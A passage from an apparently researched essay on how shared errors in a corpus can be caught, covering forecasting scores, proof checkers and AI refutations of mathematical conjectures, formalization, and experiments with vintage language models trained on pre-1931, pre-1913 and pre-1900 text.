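and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a probability of 90%, and six of them happen. The score is $0.6 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4 \times 0.9^2 = 0.33$. Someone who had given each event 60% would have scored 0.24. Agreement among forecasters does not affect either score, so if a hundred people had all given 90%, they would all have scored 0.33.

People can learn from such scores when they make many similar predictions and soon find out the results. Hammitt and Shlyakhter name weather forecasters as the classic example, because it rains about as often as their stated probabilities imply. Financial analysts, by contrast, have significantly overestimated how fast company earnings would grow.

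Official forecasts of US energy demand were overconfident too. In the 1980s the Department of Energy published low, middle and high forecasts for 1990, broken down by fuel and use. Shlyakhter and colleagues compared nearly 400 of them with actual demand. The department had not stated how likely demand was to fall between the low and high figures, so the researchers assumed a probability of 68%. On that assumption, the curve that best fits the errors puts nearly half of the outcomes more than two standard deviations from the middle forecast, compared with 5% for a bell curve. Forecasts made in 1987 were generally more accurate than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so they were just as overconfident.

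A general forecasting score is little help in detecting any particular shared error. To test for one, researchers need a question on which the accepted claim and a rival predict different outcomes. If every textbook says that a glacier moves 30 metres a year and it really moves 20, a stake planted in the ice this summer will reveal the error next summer. The outcome also has to come from observing the world, rather than from publications that may share the error. In 1950, a forecaster who predicted that the next published human chromosome count would be 48 would probably have scored well, even though the correct number is 46.

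A language model asked to forecast a past event may already have read about the outcome. ForecastBench, launched in 2024, avoids this by asking about future events. In its first results, expert human forecasters beat the best model, but models have changed too much since then for that comparison to show who is better now. The design is still sound, but forecasts can test only claims with observable consequences, preferably ones that appear soon. A false belief about who wrote an ancient poem, for example, might never affect a forecast.

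### Learning from experience instead of human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should get most of their knowledge from their own interactions with the world, and predict that such systems will acquire superhuman abilities. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, knowledge from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*).

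Silver and Sutton argue that a system that learns to imitate human reasoning will also inherit the false assumptions behind it. A system trained on the writings of a much earlier society might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits. People got past such ideas by forming hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds when the results didn't fit. Silver and Sutton conclude that an AI system needs to do the same, or it will only repeat what people already believe. According to Physics World, Silver also told an audience in Heidelberg that giving AI existing human knowledge does not answer how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

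The argument holds if a corpus would read the same whether a claim was true or false. But human data also include observations that contradict accepted conclusions, such as Hsu's cells with 46 chromosomes. A model could use those observations to question a claim without running an experiment.

Experience does not automatically correct errors either. The physicists who measured the speed of light ran experiments and still agreed on the wrong value, because they used that value to decide when their equipment was working. An AI system trained first on human text could make the same mistake by treating any result that contradicts its corpus as a faulty run. If a medical system's reward comes from doctors' approval instead of patients' recovery, it may learn whatever the doctors believe.

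Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where a system can check huge numbers of candidate solutions at almost no cost, with biology, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. She writes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that examples of the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, are still often anecdotal.

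Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden recently added language models and automated reasoning to a laboratory robot called Eve. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the system can choose questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the results with little human help. Its reported successes are new discoveries, and there does not yet seem to be a well-documented case of an AI-directed laboratory experiment overturning a widely accepted claim. Such systems may be capable of it, but the search for new findings gives little reason to test claims that every textbook already makes.

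### Choosing which claims to test

No laboratory can retest everything, so someone has to decide which unanimous claims are worth the expense. The value of a test depends on how likely it is to change a decision and how much better the new decision would be. In a simple case,

$$\text{net value} = P(\text{claim wrong}) \times P(\text{test detects it}) \times \text{cost of the error} - \text{cost of the test}.$$

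This assumes that the test never raises a false alarm and that detecting the error avoids its whole cost. The next table applies it to three claims on which all sources agree, with invented figures and tests that always detect an error:

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Cost of test | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load that a common type of bolt can carry | 0.5% | $40 million | $20,000 | $180,000 |
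| How long a vaccine lasts unrefrigerated | 5% | $2 million | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Birth year of a minor poet | 30% | $1,000 | $5,000 | −$4,700 |

The bolt's published strength is the first claim to test, even though it is almost certainly right, and the claim most likely to be wrong is the least worth testing.

The ranking changes if the test shares the original error. If all the machines that test bolts have the calibration fault that produced the published figure, another test on one of them would detect only a fifth of possible errors. Its net value would fall to $20,000, and the vaccine would rank first. A test that works on a different principle and detects 90% of errors costs more, at $50,000, but would be worth $130,000.

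The chance of error is the hardest number to estimate, and overconfidence can make a useful test look worthless. Hammitt and Shlyakhter illustrate this with a choice between an option that always pays 0 and one that pays $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is unknown but equally likely to be anywhere between $-s$ and $s$. If $s$ is at least 1, learning $\theta$ exactly before choosing is worth

$$\frac{s}{4}+\frac{1}{4s}-\frac{1}{2}.$$

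Someone who believes that $s$ is 1 will calculate that the information is worth zero, because on that belief the second option can never lose. If $s$ is really 2, the information is worth 0.125. An engineer could make the same mistake with the bolts by taking the sources' unanimity as strong evidence and putting the chance of error at 0.05% instead of 0.5%. The original test would then appear to save $20,000, exactly what it costs, and running it would seem pointless.

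Testing a random sample of unanimous claims, including those that nobody doubts, can give a better estimate of the error rate. If three out of 200 are wrong, 1.5% is a reasonable starting estimate for similar claims. If none out of 100 is wrong, the error rate is probably below 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. The tests have to be independent of the methods behind the original claims, or this estimate will be too low as well.

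## Proof and execution as outside checks

Laboratory tests need samples, instruments and money, but a computer is often enough to test a claim about numbers or software. In both cases, the result does not depend on what the corpus contains.

### How a proof checker works

A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, an author writes both the claim and the proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step. The kernel rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the axioms and what has already been proved, even if everyone believes that step is true.

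The formula $n^2+n+41$, for example, gives a prime number for every $n$ from 0 to 39. Suppose every textbook concluded that it always does. To refute them, someone only has to give the kernel $n = 40$ and the equation

$$40^2+40+41 = 1681 = 41 \times 41.$$

The kernel does the arithmetic and accepts the refutation. If the author had written 1683 by mistake, the kernel would have rejected the proof. The textbooks and the 40 successful cases don't affect the result. Neither does who wrote the proof, so a language model can submit thousands of bad attempts without doing harm.

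Running a program tests claims about software in a similar way. If every manual says that a program can sort any list, one list that comes out unsorted proves the manuals wrong. If the designers of a digital signature scheme say that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, a forgery that passes the official check refutes them. But successful runs prove much less than a failure. A million correctly sorted lists do not guarantee the next one, just as 40 primes did not guarantee the forty-first. The tester also has to know the right output, and a reference program used to supply it may contain the same fault as the program being tested.

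### Why a proof needs no new observations

When textbooks all gave the number of human chromosomes as 48, readers could not have found the mistake from the textbooks alone. But the answer to a mathematical question, such as whether $n^2+n+41$ is always prime, follows from the definitions of multiplication and prime numbers, which any library of mathematics contains. If every author in the library got the answer wrong, the library would contain a contradiction, even if nobody had noticed it.

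A model can therefore reject a belief found throughout its corpus by working out the consequences of other things in the corpus. This requires computation, possibly an enormous amount, but no new data. For some questions, the usual axioms imply neither answer.

### Four conjectures refuted in 2026

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved. AI models refuted these four in 2026:

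| Conjecture | Date of refutation | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | May | Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof |
| Jacobian, in three or more dimensions | 20 July | Direct calculation and proof checkers |
| Matrix multiplication has exponent 2 | 24 November | Lean |
| Polynomial Hirsch | 24 November | Lean |

The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that a square grid gives somewhat more than $n$ such pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. An internal OpenAI model proved that this bound fails for some $\varepsilon$. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a simplified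 proof in which $\varepsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. With $\varepsilon$ that small, $n$ would need more than $10^{37}$ digits before $n^{\varepsilon}$ reached 10, so drawing points and counting pairs would have been a hopeless way to test the conjecture.

Noga Alon calls Erdős's conjecture the common belief, and the joint introduction says that "perhaps most experts" held it. Timothy Gowers writes that he had thought about the problem a little but never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. He understood that it implied a related conjecture, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had since proved, so he expected that someone would eventually prove Erdős right too, although a false conjecture can imply a true one.

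Thomas Bloom thinks that most people who worked on the problem were trying to prove the conjecture. To find the counterexample, a mathematician had to spend serious time trying to disprove it, believe that Erdős's grid was worth generalising, and know the relevant number theory. Belief in the conjecture probably kept people from looking for a counterexample, but it did not corrupt anyone's data the way cytologists' beliefs corrupted their chromosome counts.

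The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, such a map never sends two points that are close enough together to the same place. According to the conjecture, it then never sends any two points to the same place. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample:

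$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant of this map is $-2$ everywhere, but the map sends both $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ and $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. Anyone can confirm this by hand. At the second point, $1+xy$ is $-\tfrac12$, so the first output is $-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14$, and the other two are zero. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that about 1,300 coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant, so the map is very hard to find by brute force, though quick to check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it with another proof checker, Isabelle, and report that Lean checks appeared on the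 day of the announcement.

This counterexample was less surprising than news reports suggested. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* defines a conjecture as something mathematicians believe but have not proved. But *Keller Jacobian Conjecture*, a Harvard course page, quotes a 2015 book that says people widely believed the conjecture in two dimensions and suspected it was false in higher ones. The counterexample is in three dimensions, and the two-dimensional case is still open.

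Mathematicians have both overestimated and underestimated the difficulty of matrix multiplication. The obvious way to multiply two square matrices (tables of numbers) with $n$ rows takes about $n^3$ multiplications. For centuries people thought that nothing faster was possible, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to $\log_2 7$, or about 2.81.

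By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to about 2.371. Many expected the true value to be 2, the lowest possible, since the result has $n^2$ entries. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how OpenAI's models lowered the exponent to 9/4 in October and proved in November that it can go no lower. Several researchers found their own proofs of the October result, and the computer scientist Amir Shpilka wrote *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

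The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about polytopes, solids with flat sides in any number of dimensions. It held that one can get from any corner to any other by following at most a certain number of edges, given by a fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. OpenAI released a construction in which the number of edges needed grows faster than any polynomial. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, says that a chatbot put the smallest example at $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, far too many to build on a computer.

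Researchers had no shared belief about the conjecture for this proof to overturn. Huiberts, who works on optimization, writes that some expected it to be true and others false, and that most would not have bet either way. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove it. Huiberts accepted the disproof without reading it because it came with a Lean certificate.

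### Expected claims and asserted claims

None of these conjectures was a shared error in the strict sense, because the literature presented them as unproved. Erdős offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof of his. Someone who read every paper on unit distances would have learned that the question was open, whereas a biology student in 1950 would have learned, wrongly, that humans have 48 chromosomes. The models therefore went against an expectation in their corpus, but not against anything presented there as fact. The old belief that matrix multiplication takes $n^3$ steps comes closer to a shared error, and a human corrected it.

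A correct statement that a problem is open can also become an error. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), the mathematician John D. Cook recounts asking Claude, a couple of days after the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before someone refuted it. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. Everything written before that week would have supported this answer.

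Researchers sometimes build on a statement they know is unproved. An example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that the time needed to solve a certain logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Computer scientists have proved many theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem has no fast algorithm". In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had disproved the hypothesis, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). If the hypothesis is false, those theorems are still valid, but they no longer rule out fast algorithms.

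Refutations are also a minority of AI's mathematical results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that among the 300 most-discussed open problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. That share doesn't measure how often mathematicians' expectations are wrong, because some counterexamples confirm what people suspected and the problems AI has solved are not a random sample. On the day OpenAI released the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, it also released a proof of the sunflower conjecture, which Kalai had tried to settle in another online collaboration.

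Daniel Litt, one of Alon's co-authors, observes that people pick a few questions and study them deeply, while the most successful AI work has gone through whole lists of problems. A proof checker can reject a popular belief only after someone has tried to refute it, and going through a list makes such an attempt more likely.

### Errors in accepted work

Published theorems are a better test, because their authors and readers do treat them as established. To *formalize* a theorem, someone translates it and its proof into a language such as Lean and fills in every step the original left to the reader. If a step is wrong, the kernel rejects it, no matter how many papers have cited the result.

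In 2026 the physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith reported such a case in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*. He was formalizing a widely cited 2006 paper about an extension of the standard theory of particle physics. The paper gave conditions under which the extended theory is stable, meaning its energy cannot fall without limit. The formalization exposed an error in the argument that invalidated the main theorem and had not come to light in twenty years of citations.

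Formalization does not always find such serious errors, and a faulty proof can have a true conclusion. Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025) formalized a theorem about distinguishing quantum states in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*. Researchers had already found a gap in the theorem's original proof, and others had supplied a new proof. Meiburg and colleagues had to repair some minor imprecisions in the new proof to formalize it, but the theorem held.

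In cryptography, experts usually judge a system secure because nobody has found a good attack. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) then reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

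Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, so halving it reduces the work of an attack by far more than half. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts the number of steps in the best known attack from about $2^{128}$ to $2^{64}$, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, and expert review exists to find such weaknesses, so the field had not permanently accepted the error. But the reviewers' failure to find an attack had counted in HAWK's favour, perhaps too much, because their failures were not independent if they all tried variations of the same known methods.

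### When the formal statement is not what people meant

A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement expresses what they meant. In Lean, for example, 2 minus 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which cannot be negative. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore look the same in Lean but mean something different.

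A statement can also be true only because it describes things that don't exist. A checker would accept a proof that every even prime above 2 is a multiple of 7, because there are no such primes. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) looked for this problem in the matrix proof. Part of that proof shows that certain networks cannot be small, which would mean little if no such networks existed. The audit proved that they exist. It also ran OpenAI's formal proof through two separate checking programs, and both accepted it. This guards against a bug in one checker, but not against an error in the statement they both checked.

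Maier found a small mismatch in the same work. OpenAI's manuscript covers methods that use division, but the Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The mismatch hardly matters for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that removing the divisions doesn't change it over infinite number systems. But someone had to read the formal definitions and know Strassen's result to tell that the mismatch was harmless.

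An author could also slip in the desired conclusion as an extra axiom. Maier describes a tool called Comparator that guards against this by checking that a proof establishes exactly the given statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The axioms could be wrong. In 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that the logical system on which Gottlob Frege had tried to base arithmetic contained a contradiction. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a checker built on Frege's axioms would have accepted a proof that 2 + 2 = 5. Mathematicians have found no contradiction in Lean's axioms, but if there were one, every Lean proof would depend on the same inconsistent axioms.

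Software specifications are much more likely to contain a shared mistake, because they describe the world. Suppose a hospital in 1950 had ordered a program to flag every patient whose cells did not have 48 chromosomes. A checker could have proved that the program met this specification, but the program would have flagged nearly every healthy person, because human cells normally have 46.

### Claims without a checker

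Many mathematical results still have no formal proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 problems on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later. The three were about algebraic geometry, and Maier attributes their withdrawal to a sign error. A formal proof would have exposed the wrong sign, but none of the three had one. The withdrawals do not give an error rate, since they include only mistakes that someone noticed within a day. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the results in computer science and related fields, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

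Most claims outside mathematics and software cannot be formally proved. The number of human chromosomes does not follow from any axioms, so somebody has to count them in a cell. No calculation can establish what William Stewart said about infectious diseases in the 1960s, or whether removing tumours from the lungs prolongs life.

Moral claims are even harder to check. A checker could verify that a conclusion about the treatment of animals, for example, follows from certain premises. But people who disagree about such questions often disagree about the premises, and no experiment or program would settle those.

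## Whether a model can use evidence that contradicts its corpus

An experiment that contradicts what every source teaches rarely shows which belief is wrong, whereas a proof checker identifies the exact step that fails. Someone has to work out where the error is, and sometimes it is in the measurement itself. A language model has to make the same judgement when a user gives it evidence that conflicts with its training data.

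### Which assumption to give up

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis on its own. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general in 1951, and philosophers now call it the *Duhem-Quine problem*. Suppose a theory $T$ and assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$ together imply that something will happen. If it doesn't happen, then

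$$\neg(T \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n).$$

At least one of these statements is false, but logic alone cannot determine which.

In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and his calculations led to the discovery of Neptune. In 1859 he again proposed an unseen planet, this time near the Sun, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found one. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 by replacing Newton's law.

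Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in an invisible medium, the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular arms and recombined them, using an apparatus that floated on mercury, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes. If light moves through the ether at speed $c$ and the apparatus at speed $v$, a return trip along an arm of length $L$ takes

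$$\frac{L}{c-v}+\frac{L}{c+v}=\frac{2L}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{1-v^2/c^2}$$

in the direction of motion, but only

$$\frac{2L}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

at right angles to it. Turning the apparatus by 90 degrees swaps the arms. At the Earth's orbital speed of 30 km/s, this should have moved the resulting pattern of light and dark bands by 0.4 of the distance between bands. Michelson and Morley concluded that the actual shift was probably less than a fortieth of that.

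Physicists could save the rest of their theory by giving up any of several assumptions:

| Assumption | Who gave it up | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The ether stays still as the Earth moves through it | Michelson | The Earth drags nearby ether along |
| The arms keep their length | Hendrik Lorentz | Moving through the ether shortens objects |
| The speed of light does not depend on its source | Walther Ritz | Light leaves at speed $c$ relative to its source |
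| Observers in relative motion agree on times and distances | Einstein | They agree on the speed of light instead |

Lorentz's shortening multiplies the first travel time by $\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, which makes it equal to the second. His finished theory made the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity, so repeating the experiment more precisely could not have shown which was right. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's theory largely because it didn't need an ether that nobody could detect.

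When evidence contradicts a set of assumptions, people's confidence in each one affects which they blame. Suppose a cytologist in 1950 is 99% sure that humans have 48 chromosomes and thinks the only alternative is 46. The cytologist also expects 70% of preparations to be good. Good preparations always show the true number, and bad ones show 46 10% of the time, whatever the true number. A count of 46 then has a probability of 3% if the true number is 48 and 73% if it is 46. After one count of 46, the probability of 48 is still 80%, so it is reasonable to blame the preparation. A second count of 46, from an independent preparation, lowers it to 14%. But a cytologist who dismisses the first count and goes back to being 99% sure will dismiss the second one too.

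Evidence in one conversation does not change a language model's parameters, so the model begins the next conversation with the same confidence in its corpus, unless developers retrain it or give it a record of that evidence.

### Models trained only on old text

We now know many of the mistakes physicists were making in 1900. Researchers can therefore train a model only on text from before a certain date, give it evidence against a belief in that text, and compare its answer with what scientists later learned. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on everything people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes several attempts to build such "vintage" models.

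One of the largest models trained on historical text is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Keeping later knowledge out was difficult because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. The researchers filtered the corpus with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of Talkie could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and the current one has picked up some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Only leaked text about physics, such as a later textbook, could supply the answers to a physics test.

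Modern knowledge can also enter during processing. Levine and colleagues found that the best current software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. Older software makes so many errors that, for the same amount of computation, a model learns only 30% as efficiently from its transcriptions as from human ones. The researchers also used Claude to grade Talkie's answers while training it to hold conversations, and they acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits.

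Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more precautions against leaks in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices from the text. To teach the model to follow instructions, they used only responses made up of words from an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the". They still consider it hard to eliminate leaks completely.

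Both teams checked their cutoffs by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of historical events. Talkie assigned lower probability to events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found a similar drop for vintage models on 2,344 events, but little change over time for a modern model from Meta. These averages show that the cutoffs had an effect, but they would be unlikely to reveal whether a few later pages about one experiment had leaked into the corpus.

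### GPT-1900 and the physics of 1905

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, directly tested whether a vintage model could use contrary evidence. His model, GPT-1900, has about 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text, nominally all from before 1900. In his prompts, he described observations, listed the classical assumptions they contradict, and asked which assumption fails.

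One prompt concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons, but only light of a higher frequency gives them more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in separate packets, later called photons. GPT-1900 once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's proposal. Hla also reported occasional success with the equivalence principle, the idea behind general relativity that a person in a closed lift cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration.

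According to 张, GPT-1900 failed most of the time and usually imitated the wording of old physics books without connecting the observations. Hla found that further training on physics texts made the model favour classical concepts more strongly, which is unsurprising because nearly all of those texts gave classical explanations.

The prompts also made the task easier than it was for physicists in 1900, who had to notice that an oddity was important and that an assumption they had never questioned might be responsible for it. Hla's model received the relevant observations and a short list of assumptions that might be wrong. For the equivalence principle, it also received Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. Hla warns that he selected the evidence, that a modern language model judged the answers, and that GPT-1900 is small.

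A modern judge can misjudge answers, and it can also add its own knowledge to what the model learns from the evidence. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version of GPT-1900 that Hla trained with rewards for its reasoning about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. If a judge that is familiar with photons gives higher rewards to answers that resemble the photon theory, training will make such answers more common, even though no modern text enters the corpus.

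The corpus may also have included text from after 1900. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* presents a stricter version and notes that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". The version that Hla trained with rewards was probably built on the standard base, since its listed base is the same size, 22 billion tokens. This makes that version's few successes harder to interpret.

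GPT-1900's failures are also hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues gave several vintage models a set of difficult school science questions, most with four options. GPT-1900's base model got 23.9% right, about what it would get by guessing. A model that cannot answer questions like these would probably fail to revise physics even if it had no bias toward classical ideas.

No one seems to have published a repetition with a larger model yet. *GPT-1905*, by Hla (writing as mhla), describes a sister model trained on 40 billion tokens of text that ends just before special relativity, but that model is the same size and has no published test results of this kind. Talkie is four times as large, and its creators mention Hassabis's idea but have not reported trying it.

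Researchers could repeat the test without relying on what the model writes. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Talkie scored best when models were measured by the probability they gave to authentic answers from the period, but vintage models did worse than commercial ones at writing answers. Researchers could therefore give Talkie the photoelectric evidence and measure whether that evidence raises the probability of Einstein's explanation relative to a classical one. This would separate the effect of the evidence from the quality of the writing and would not need a modern judge, although people would still have to write the two explanations.

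### Famous discoveries with the names removed

Modern models reason much better than GPT-1900, but their training data includes how past scientific questions were resolved. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried to separate reasoning from memory by disguising famous episodes from the history of science. An open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. For example, the two explanations for why distant exploding stars look fainter than expected were that the expansion of the universe is accelerating and that dust dims them.

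The researchers used three historical episodes and two invented ones. In some trials they gave the real names, and in others they replaced every name with a meaningless one. The disguised versions came with or without figures for how well each explanation fitted the data. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Episode | Named | Disguised, with figures | Disguised, without figures |
|---|---|---|---|
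| Accelerating universe or dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New kind of crystal or several ordinary ones grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that on these episodes the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer instead of judging the evidence. The relativity episode supports this, because the model never got it wrong and relativity's best-known formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

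But recall cannot explain the whole drop, because accuracy fell from 83% to 25% on the invented episodes, which had no history to remember. The names must have helped in some other way, perhaps by indicating what each quantity was. A physicist might also struggle with a theory whose terms had all lost their meaning. The percentages come from only 12 repeats of each of five episodes, so a different choice of episodes could have changed them considerably.

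### Worlds with different laws

Another way to make memorized answers useless is to change the facts. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro everyday descriptions of events in worlds with unfamiliar physics. The models had to infer the laws, state them precisely, predict new events and then review their own work.

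In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. If a steady push moves a cart one metre in the first second there, the cart will have moved two metres after two seconds. In our world, starting from rest and without friction, it would have moved four. A model that reverts to ordinary physics will correctly predict that the cart goes further in two seconds than in one, but it will predict four metres instead of two.

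The models passed all the required stages in 6 of 15 attempts in this world, and did equally well in a world that follows Aristotle's physics. They failed all 15 attempts in the most complicated world, which has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. There they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated the amount with a standard formula. When an attempt contained an error, the model reviewed its own work and reported no errors in at least two thirds of cases.

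So these models could sometimes use evidence that contradicted physics their whole corpus supports, but not reliably. The pass rates do not show how often the corpus caused a failure, because one ordinary mistake at any stage was enough to fail. Models can also miss a law that agrees with everything they have learned. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues at MIT gave an AI model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it produced a different wrong law for each system.

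### Ecology in reverse

*Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha, 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns in data without being told what to find. A language model proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it. The system accepts the hypothesis only if the effect is large enough and statistically significant, both in the data the model has explored and in data held back for the final test. Every few rounds, the model reviews which hypotheses have passed and failed, and suggests what to try next.

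To check that the system was not just repeating ecology textbooks, the researchers altered a table of 800 wildlife observations so that five well-known relationships disappeared or reversed. For example, they moved 70% of the fungi, which usually peak in autumn, to spring. They also kept birds at the same latitude all year and gave insects wider ranges than mammals.

The model kept proposing hypotheses from its prior knowledge throughout the 50 rounds. Reviewing earlier results led it to make more proposals based on the data, but did not stop it from making proposals based on prior knowledge. Most proposals failed the final test, and those that passed followed the altered data. The researchers counted a proposal as based on the data if the model had examined the table while forming it. This measure is rough, because a model can examine a table and still propose a hypothesis from its prior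 knowledge.

The system reached conclusions that contradicted its corpus, mainly because it accepted only what passed a statistical test. Learning from experience, as Silver and Sutton propose, would need a similar safeguard. But the system would not have found a spring peak for fungi if the model had never proposed one.

Altered facts are also a flawed way to test whether models respond well to evidence, because a model that believed every table would pass but be easy to mislead. The real fungi had not moved to spring, so an ecologist who saw the table and suspected that someone had tampered with the dates would have been right. In 2011 physicists in Italy measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light, but the cause was a loose cable. A better test would mix cases like that one with cases like Michelson and Morley's, and score models on whether they give up the right assumption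 in each.

### Whether larger models would do better

The vintage models' results give some reason to expect larger models to do better. On the science questions that GPT-1900 answered no better than chance, Talkie got 35.6% right. Levine and colleagues also showed vintage models of several sizes a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new programs. The models improved slowly with more computation, but every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model wrote a program to decode a cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding program to a minus.

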